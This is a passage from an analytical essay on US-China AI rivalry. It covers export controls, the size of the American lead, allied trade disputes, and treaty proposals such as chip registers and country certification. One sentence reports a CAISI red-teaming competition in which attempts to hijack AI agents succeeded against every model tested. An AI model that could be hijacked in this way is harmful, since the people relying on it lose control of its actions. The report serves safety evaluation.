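The two-team version also leaves out the other American companies. If the runner-up is another firm in San Francisco, 0.05 behind and with an enmity of 0.2, that firm alone limits the leader to a safety level of 0.25, however far behind China is. Export controls can't widen the gap between two American firms. Amodei's second step, coordination among companies in democracies, addresses this problem, but he says some useful forms of coordination face legal obstacles and need government support.

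Another simplification in the model is that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. A laboratory in second place can release a model that helps a criminal build a weapon, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. When both the lead and enmity double, the leader's safety stays the same, but the follower's falls from 0.15 to 0.05, because in equilibrium it is lower than the leader's by the size of the lead. A policy could therefore increase the overall danger by making the follower less careful, even if the leader is as careful as before.

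Finally, the lead in the model is fixed, but a real lead can be used up, lost through theft or rebuilt. Recent work on slowing AI development is mostly about how a lead changes in these ways.

### How large the lead is and how long it lasts

Judging by public models, the American lead over China appears to be about six months. A commenter in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026), a LessWrong forum thread, compared scores on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on October 23, scored 162. The first American model to exceed that score was GPT-5.5 Pro, on April 23. In May, Anthropic said the American lead was "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain.

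The six-month estimate may understate the gap, because American companies keep some of their strongest models from the public. It may also overstate what Chinese laboratories can do independently, if they reach high scores partly by copying the answers of American models. A result from one model on one index is weak evidence for policy, though other recent judgements put the gap at roughly the same size.

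The lead in chips is much larger. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, a post for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Anthropic cites an estimate of about 11 times if Washington tightens its export controls. Parrack concludes that the United States can run AI research below full speed without losing its lead, for example by capping the compute that laboratories devote to it, while continuing to deploy AI elsewhere. If both countries split their compute between research and other uses in the same proportions, American laboratories could cut research compute by two-thirds and still have three times as much as China.

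A protected lead would let the leader slow down without immediately losing first place, which is a serious argument for the controls as a safety measure. But a roughly ninefold advantage in compute has so far produced a lead of only about six months, so Chinese laboratories might close much of the gap if American ones slowed their research.

Anthropic attributes the poor rate to Chinese laboratories smuggling and renting chips and distilling American models. If so, the gap would widen once the US government stopped these practices. The explanation also supports slowing down, because a laboratory that keeps up by copying has less to copy when the leader slows. A month's delay by American laboratories would therefore shorten the US lead by less than a month, though nobody has measured how much less.

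Compute shortages seem to hold Chinese laboratories back. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said that supplying controlled American chips to China would have a "huge, really huge" effect. Executives who want Beijing to permit imports have reason to stress the shortage, and Anthropic has reason to quote them, but similar complaints from Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek make the general point credible. This evidence does not show how good Chinese models would have been with unrestricted supplies.

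Lifland's group has estimated how much time particular measures would gain. The main measure is a waiting period before a company may use a new and much stronger model to help develop the next. Amodei suggests an initial period of 60 to 90 days.

| Measure or goal | Delay | Comparison with a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one large training run | 2 to 3 days before dangerous abilities arrive | Negligible |
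| 14-day wait, which Anthropic will try | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research | Fits easily |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months before AI fully automates AI research | Fits |
| Amodei's extra time for safety research | 1 to 2 years | Far too long |
| Lifland's requirement for very low risk | Many years | Far too long |

The first three delays are medians from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, and the third assumes that companies apply the wait to every small improvement. The estimates are still useful for a rough comparison with the American lead, which is long enough for every measure that Amodei has so far quantified but much too short for the year or two he hopes to gain. A lead of 12 to 24 months would cover that, but the United States does not have one yet. Lifland considers even a lead of that length inadequate and concludes that very low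 risk probably requires an international agreement.

Slowing down also uses up the lead. If American companies spend six months on caution while China keeps going, Chinese laboratories will have caught up by the end, and both sides will have stronger models. That is the neck-and-neck race Anthropic wants to avoid. To prevent that, the controls would have to rebuild the lead as fast as caution used it up, or the pause would have to produce an agreement before the lead ran out.

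A leader also might not use its lead for safety. The United States has restricted chip exports since October 2022 and has been ahead the whole time, but Amodei did not call for companies to slow down until September 2026. He cited the faster pace of AI research since the summer and the Hugging Face incident. A comfortable lead may have made the proposal easier to accept, but it did not prompt it.

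### Whether hostility has grown

No published survey measures enmity (e), or anything close to it, among Chinese leaders, and the nearest evidence concerns ordinary people. A 2026 reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, cites a study which found that describing adversaries in negative terms makes the public more resistant to cooperating with them against shared threats. The writer, a freelance policy adviser, concedes that the study did not look at political leaders. This evidence supports the idea that talk can raise enmity, but does not establish by how much or for whom.

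Statements from Beijing are weak evidence too, since officials routinely denounce American policy. Ten days after China's Commerce Ministry attacked Amodei's essay, the two governments announced an AI dialogue during Xi's visit to the White House. Fear may be easier to observe than hostility. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst compared Anthropic's Mythos model to a "fully automatic Gatling gun" facing people who were still sharpening swords. Such alarm may have helped bring Beijing to the AI talks, but it could equally push China to speed up its own AI programme.

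Only one of the formula's two terms has been estimated, and only roughly, so anyone who claims that export controls have made AI safer or more dangerous is relying on a guess about how Chinese leaders feel.

### Competition with China in American regulation

Rivalry can affect safety by changing the rules a country adopts at home, even without any contact between the two governments. American politicians have repeatedly used competition as an argument against regulation. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and three days later issued another that made global AI dominance the aim of American policy. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, arguing that American companies were in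 a race with adversaries and needed freedom from burdensome rules.

Leavy (2026) raised the same objection to Amodei's September proposal in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* and praised Trump for posts that week about winning.

The argument that regulation would help China does not always prevail. In the summer of 2025, supporters of a ban on state AI regulation warned that a patchwork of state rules would help China, but the Senate removed the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Senators had other objections, including the loss of state laws protecting children and artists, so the vote doesn't show that they rejected the point about China. That September, California required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

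Rivalry has also led to more oversight. Biden's reporting rule rested on the Defense Production Act, a national security law. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic began as a restriction on foreigners, but the company ended up promising officials earlier access to its strongest models. Amodei reports that the later White House Accord on Super Intelligence called for steps similar to his embedded evaluators across the whole industry. An administration that often talks about beating China has therefore endorsed closer scrutiny of American laboratories, though it has not required it.

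Oversight of this kind follows the government's security concerns, which overlap only partly with safety. Eight days before the June order, which dealt with who could use two existing models, Anthropic published a warning that AI might soon be able to improve itself. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* judged that warning arguably more important than the order. A government worried about foreign spies will test a model for hacking ability and guard its weights, which both help prevent misuse by anyone. It has less reason to ask whether the developer can control the model, unless it also believes an uncontrolled American model would harm Americans.

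Abu Baker reasons that because the race is not that close, American companies could slow down for a month without losing first place, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could begin without waiting for China. A 60- to 90-day wait would shorten the American lead by about two months on Lifland's estimate, a third of the gap between public models. Opponents of such a rule can still call it expensive or unworkable, but on the available estimates it would not give China the lead, though a year's delay could.

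## Allies, third countries and rival blocs

An AI agreement would need the consent of other governments besides those of the United States and China. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about a million H100-equivalents of compute in other countries. Much of the world's advanced chipmaking equipment comes from the Netherlands and Japan, and the European Union has the broadest AI law of any large market. Economic nationalism strains US relations with these countries too, because the United States uses access to its market and its chips to influence their rules.

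### American pressure on digital rules

*The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes a White House memorandum from early in Trump's second term, which warned that the United States would investigate foreign taxes and regulations that it thought discriminated against American firms and punish them with tariffs. In August 2025 Trump also threatened to restrict exports of American chips to countries that kept such rules. By October 2026 he was threatening 100 percent tariffs on countries that introduced digital taxes.

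Canada gave way fastest in the dispute over digital services taxes, which are unrelated to AI safety. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's 3 percent tax, which Ottawa had expected to raise about C$7 billion over five years, and Canada dropped it two days later. Britain has kept its own 2 percent tax, though Kirkwood cites reports from August 2026 that Prime Minister Andy Burnham's government was willing to discuss it.

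In April 2025 American diplomats in Brussels lobbied against the EU AI Act's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. In November the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Five days later Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told EU ministers that they should loosen their digital rules if they wanted lower tariffs on steel and aluminium.

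American pressure may have made delaying parts of the EU's AI Act more attractive, but there were other reasons. Dozens of European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had asked for a two-year pause in July 2025, and the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. The proposal also left in place the duty of developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce catastrophic risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code that spells out this duty, although their own government had opposed it. The part of the Act that matters most for safety cooperation therefore survived the pressure of 2025 largely intact. A country with a smaller market would find it harder to resist such pressure, as Canada found.

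### The Technology Prosperity Deal

A trade dispute between the United States and Britain tested whether such disputes between allies interrupt safety work. On September 18, 2025, the two governments signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, which covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. They promised that the American institute CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute would work more closely on measurement standards, on understanding the most advanced models, and on exchanging staff.

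The memorandum creates no legal obligations, and it takes effect only "alongside substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement. The two governments therefore agreed in writing to link the institutes' planned work to tariffs and farm goods.

Within three months, the United States used that link to suspend its technology deal with Britain. Officials confirmed the suspension on December 15, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). The British side said it followed American demands for concessions outside technology. Reuters' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (2025) lists digital regulation and food standards as the disputed subjects. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Britain must make "substantial progress" in the trade talks before the deal could resume,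 TRT World reported.

British ministers avoided the word "suspended". Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026) records that the junior minister Kanishka Narayan, asked directly in January, said only that the government looked forward to "resuming work on this partnership". Talks restarted in February. In May an MP asked about progress on the ministerial working group promised in the memorandum. The June 5 answer, in the UK Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026), mentions continuing discussions but not the group. In late October Kirkwood described the deal's revival as partial, with the digital tax and online safety rules still unresolved.

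There is no public sign that the two institutes stopped working together. Their own agreement dates from April 2024, and the 2025 memorandum does not change existing agreements. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, apparently published in early 2026, describes a paper written with the British institute and several companies. More than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents built on 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against every model. Much of that work probably predates the suspension, so it is weak evidence that cooperation continued afterwards. Both institutes still belonged to the international network of institutes when it met in Seoul in July, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

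It is less clear whether the suspension delayed new work, such as further staff exchanges. A minister who was asked in the House of Lords how it affected cooperation on AI cited progress in quantum research and fusion but gave no examples in AI, according to Parallel Parliament.

The White House posed a more direct threat to the institute's work in September 2026, when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the stated aim was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. Washington had dropped the request by October 11, while the disputes over taxes and online safety were still open. If the request was meant as leverage in the trade talks, Washington gave it up without any visible return, so security is the more likely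 motive, perhaps mixed with a wish to put American agencies first.

Britain has since looked for other partners. On October 13 it renewed an agreement with Canada to share information about AI risks and coordinate evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The two countries can pool their expertise but cannot guarantee each other access to American models. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham called for a G20 agreement in 2027, when Britain will chair the group.

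### Third countries as enforcers

The November 2026 chip rule makes companies in Southeast Asia and Brazil investigate Chinese customers on behalf of the US government. A Malaysian data center can rent chips to a Chinese company without breaking Malaysian law, but it may lose its supply of chips if it rents out too many without an American licence, and Malaysia's government has no say in the decision.

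Washington has also enlisted governments directly. In July 2025 Malaysia began to require permits for exporting American AI chips or moving them through its territory. In a trade agreement that October, it promised to cooperate with American export controls and to keep its companies from undermining them. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that had pushed Malaysia to negotiate, which weakened Malaysia's reason to keep the promise.

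Singapore says it has no duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls. When investigators found that servers probably containing Nvidia chips had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to the suppliers about who would use the servers.

The MATCH Act, one of the bills Beijing denounced in July, would put similar pressure on richer allies. It would give the Netherlands, Japan and others a deadline to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking machines in China. If they missed it, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies' machines, on the grounds that these contain American technology.

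In October 2023 Washington claimed control over exports of two older ASML machines because they contained American parts. The Netherlands regained formal control of these exports in September 2024 by introducing its own licence requirement, which was the policy Washington wanted. ASML then began applying to the Dutch government for licences again.

Following American policy can also disrupt allies' supply chains. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips, belonged to a Chinese company on Washington's export blacklist. The American Affiliates Rule of September 2025 would have extended the restrictions to Nexperia. A day after the rule came out, the Dutch government took control of major decisions at the company, citing fears that its Chinese chief executive would move production and know-how abroad. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers ran short of parts. The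 Dutch government suspended its order in November. It denied acting for Washington, though court papers showed that American officials had told it the chief executive would probably have to leave.

This pressure has helped verification in one way, because Malaysia's permits create records of where chips go, which a treaty's chip register could use. But a country that gives such records only to the United States is siding against China, a large trading partner. Reporting to a body that both countries help run would be easier to defend to Beijing, so some third countries might welcome a treaty that replaced their present role.

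### National AI programs

Several governments want to depend less on foreign suppliers. The EU plans up to five "gigafactories", each a data center with about 100,000 advanced AI chips, and is putting €20 billion towards them. South Korea, India and the Gulf states are also building large national computing clusters. Most of this hardware comes from Nvidia, so the programs reduce dependence on American cloud companies and models more than on American export policy.

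In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system running on Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei, but her office withdrew the statement the next day. A week earlier, the US Bureau of Industry and Security had warned that using those chips could break its export controls.

Britain has looked to the EU as an alternative to its stalled technology partnership with the United States. In June 2026 Peter Kyle, then business secretary, proposed a UK-EU partnership modelled on the American one, according to *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU* (Martuscelli, 2026). Six months earlier, *American-British Trade and Technology Partnership* (2025), published by the Polish institute PISM, had predicted that the American deal would strengthen a US-British technology bloc and might weaken the EU's influence. Washington suspended the deal three days after PISM published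 the paper.

National programs add parties that would have to consent to an agreement. If the EU filled all five gigafactories with chips as fast as the H200, they could finish the example run of 10^27 operations in about 58 days. The gigafactories would be easy to count, though, because governments will help pay for them and their locations will be public. It would be harder to get the EU to accept limits that the United States and China had negotiated without it.

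### What the two powers offer

The United States and China are both recruiting partners, and their offers differ in how much they say about safety.

| Offer | What partners get | What it contains on safety |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Exports Program (2025) | Packages of American chips, models and applications, with government support | Sellers must include measures to secure the models; buyers need not regulate AI |
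| Pax Silica, a US-led group (December 2025) | Cooperation on minerals, chips, energy and AI infrastructure with partners such as Japan, South Korea and Britain | Protection of sensitive technology from rivals, but no testing of models |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, proposed by China (July 2025) | Membership of a body based in Shanghai and help with AI for developing countries | A plan published with the proposal calls for risk assessments, shared information on threats and common standards, without inspections or penalties |

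China's proposal covers safety more fully than the American programs do, but its promises are easy to make because nobody would check them. The American programs are more useful to a government that wants a data center soon. China can supply good models for free but has too few advanced chips for its own companies.

MacCarthy and Schonander also mention an idea floated at the G7 summit in June 2026 for a US-led coalition to shape AI rules. They want the US-China safety dialogue to remain a technical exchange, separate from both this coalition and the Chinese organisation. This would keep the two groups' competition for members out of the dialogue, but it would also leave most countries' safety rules to organisations that compete for their business.

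### Chips in return for safety rules

Trade restrictions could support safety rules if they applied to countries that stayed outside the rules, much as the chemical weapons treaty restricts trade with non-members. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international AI agency would set safety standards and monitor compliance. Members would agree not to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant.

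Belfield would build the system in four steps:

1. The members give each advanced chip a unique number and record its owner in a register. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start.
2. Every buyer and reseller signs for the chips it receives, and auditors check a random sample. The last recorded holder is responsible for any chip that goes missing, which in the Megaspeed case would have meant Megaspeed.
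3. Chipmakers add security features, such as location checks.
4. The members withhold advanced chips from countries that do not take part.

The ban would cover fewer than one in 400,000 of the world's chips, so it would barely affect ordinary electronics. Belfield thinks it would work because AI chips go out of date too fast for a country to rely on a stockpile. The producing countries would join because none of them wants its own rules undercut by a "compute haven", the AI equivalent of a tax haven.

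The members would have to decide how many chips a non-member may still buy. The table below shows how long a non-member would need to complete the example run with chips as fast as the H200. The last column assumes that better methods keep cutting the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year.

| Chips allowed | Time for the run now | Time for an equally capable model in two years |
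|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 4 years | 5 months |
| 50,000 | 19 months | 2 months |
| 100,000 | 10 months | 1 month |

A quota that is safe today would therefore be too generous in two years. The members would have to keep reducing it while their own companies bought more and more chips. Belfield expects complaints that a few countries are deciding who may have a technology, like those made about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He names Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as importers that might resent the conditions.

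The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule, with its quotas for a middle tier of countries, came closest to this arrangement. Data centers that met security conditions could get more chips, but those conditions dealt mainly with theft and diversion rather than the safety of model training. The next administration abandoned the rule within four months. A government asked to set up an AI regulator in return for chips would have reason to doubt that the supply would last. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes Belfield's proposal with treaties whose verification body can inspect every member. Such a treaty would be harder to abandon than a rule issued by one agency.

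Belfield doubts that China would join the agency, because of its general rivalry with the United States, its objections to the chip controls, and American fears of espionage. Belfield expects the members to be American allies, but argues that the agreement would still offer China more than the present controls do, since China could gain access to chips by complying.

Access to American chips is a weaker reward for China than it was in 2024. China has since turned down most of the H200s it could have bought, and it has domestically made chips equivalent to about 900,000 H100s. Access remains a strong reward for Malaysia or the Gulf states.

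An agreement without China could still cover most of the world's AI computing power. On ChinaTalk's estimates, about 18 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents are outside China, including those that Chinese companies rent. The 1.8 million inside China would be enough for six training runs of the example's size at once. The agreement could prevent secret training in third countries and give inspectors practice, but it would not reassure Washington about Beijing. Beijing would probably see it as the existing chip controls with more countries enforcing them.

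### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 paper by the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies or models. The organisation's auditors would check whether each government has adequate AI rules and enforces them, and governments would regulate their own companies. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries and could stop selling chips to those countries.

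Aviation and banking already work somewhat like this. The US aviation regulator does not let airlines add flights to the United States if their home country's safety oversight falls short. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks then treat customers from those countries with more suspicion.

Under certification, auditors would mostly examine laws and regulators, so companies would expose fewer secrets than in a data center inspection. But verification would be weaker, because a government could pass a good audit and still hide a training run. The proposal also leaves out military AI. The import ban would be hard to apply, because customs officers cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part.

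The penalty for staying out depends on the members' share of a country's trade. Suppose that adopting the rules would cost a country 3 units and that losing all its trade in the affected goods would cost it 10. The country would gain by joining if members accounted for more than 30 percent of that trade.

Now suppose that China ran a rival scheme with looser rules, which cost only 1 to adopt, and that each bloc refused to trade with the other's members. A country with 40 percent of its trade in the Western bloc and 30 percent in the Chinese one would lose 6 by joining the West (3 for the rules and 3 in lost trade) but only 5 by joining China (1 for the rules and 4 in lost trade). It would do better to join China, even though it trades more with the West. Rival schemes could therefore lower safety standards as well as divide trade, unless each recognised the other's certificates.

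China's participation is more plausible here than in a secure chips agreement. China belongs to the Financial Action Task Force and, like the United States, has let foreign assessors examine its banking rules. It already requires companies to submit public generative AI services for a security assessment. The United States might have more trouble qualifying, because no federal law requires developers to test their models before release, and Kratsios has warned against global governance of AI.

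China and the United States would have little to fear from failing an audit of their AI rules, because few governments would stop importing their goods in response. Certification could put real pressure on a country like Malaysia, but the two countries with the most compute would have to restrain each other by direct agreement.
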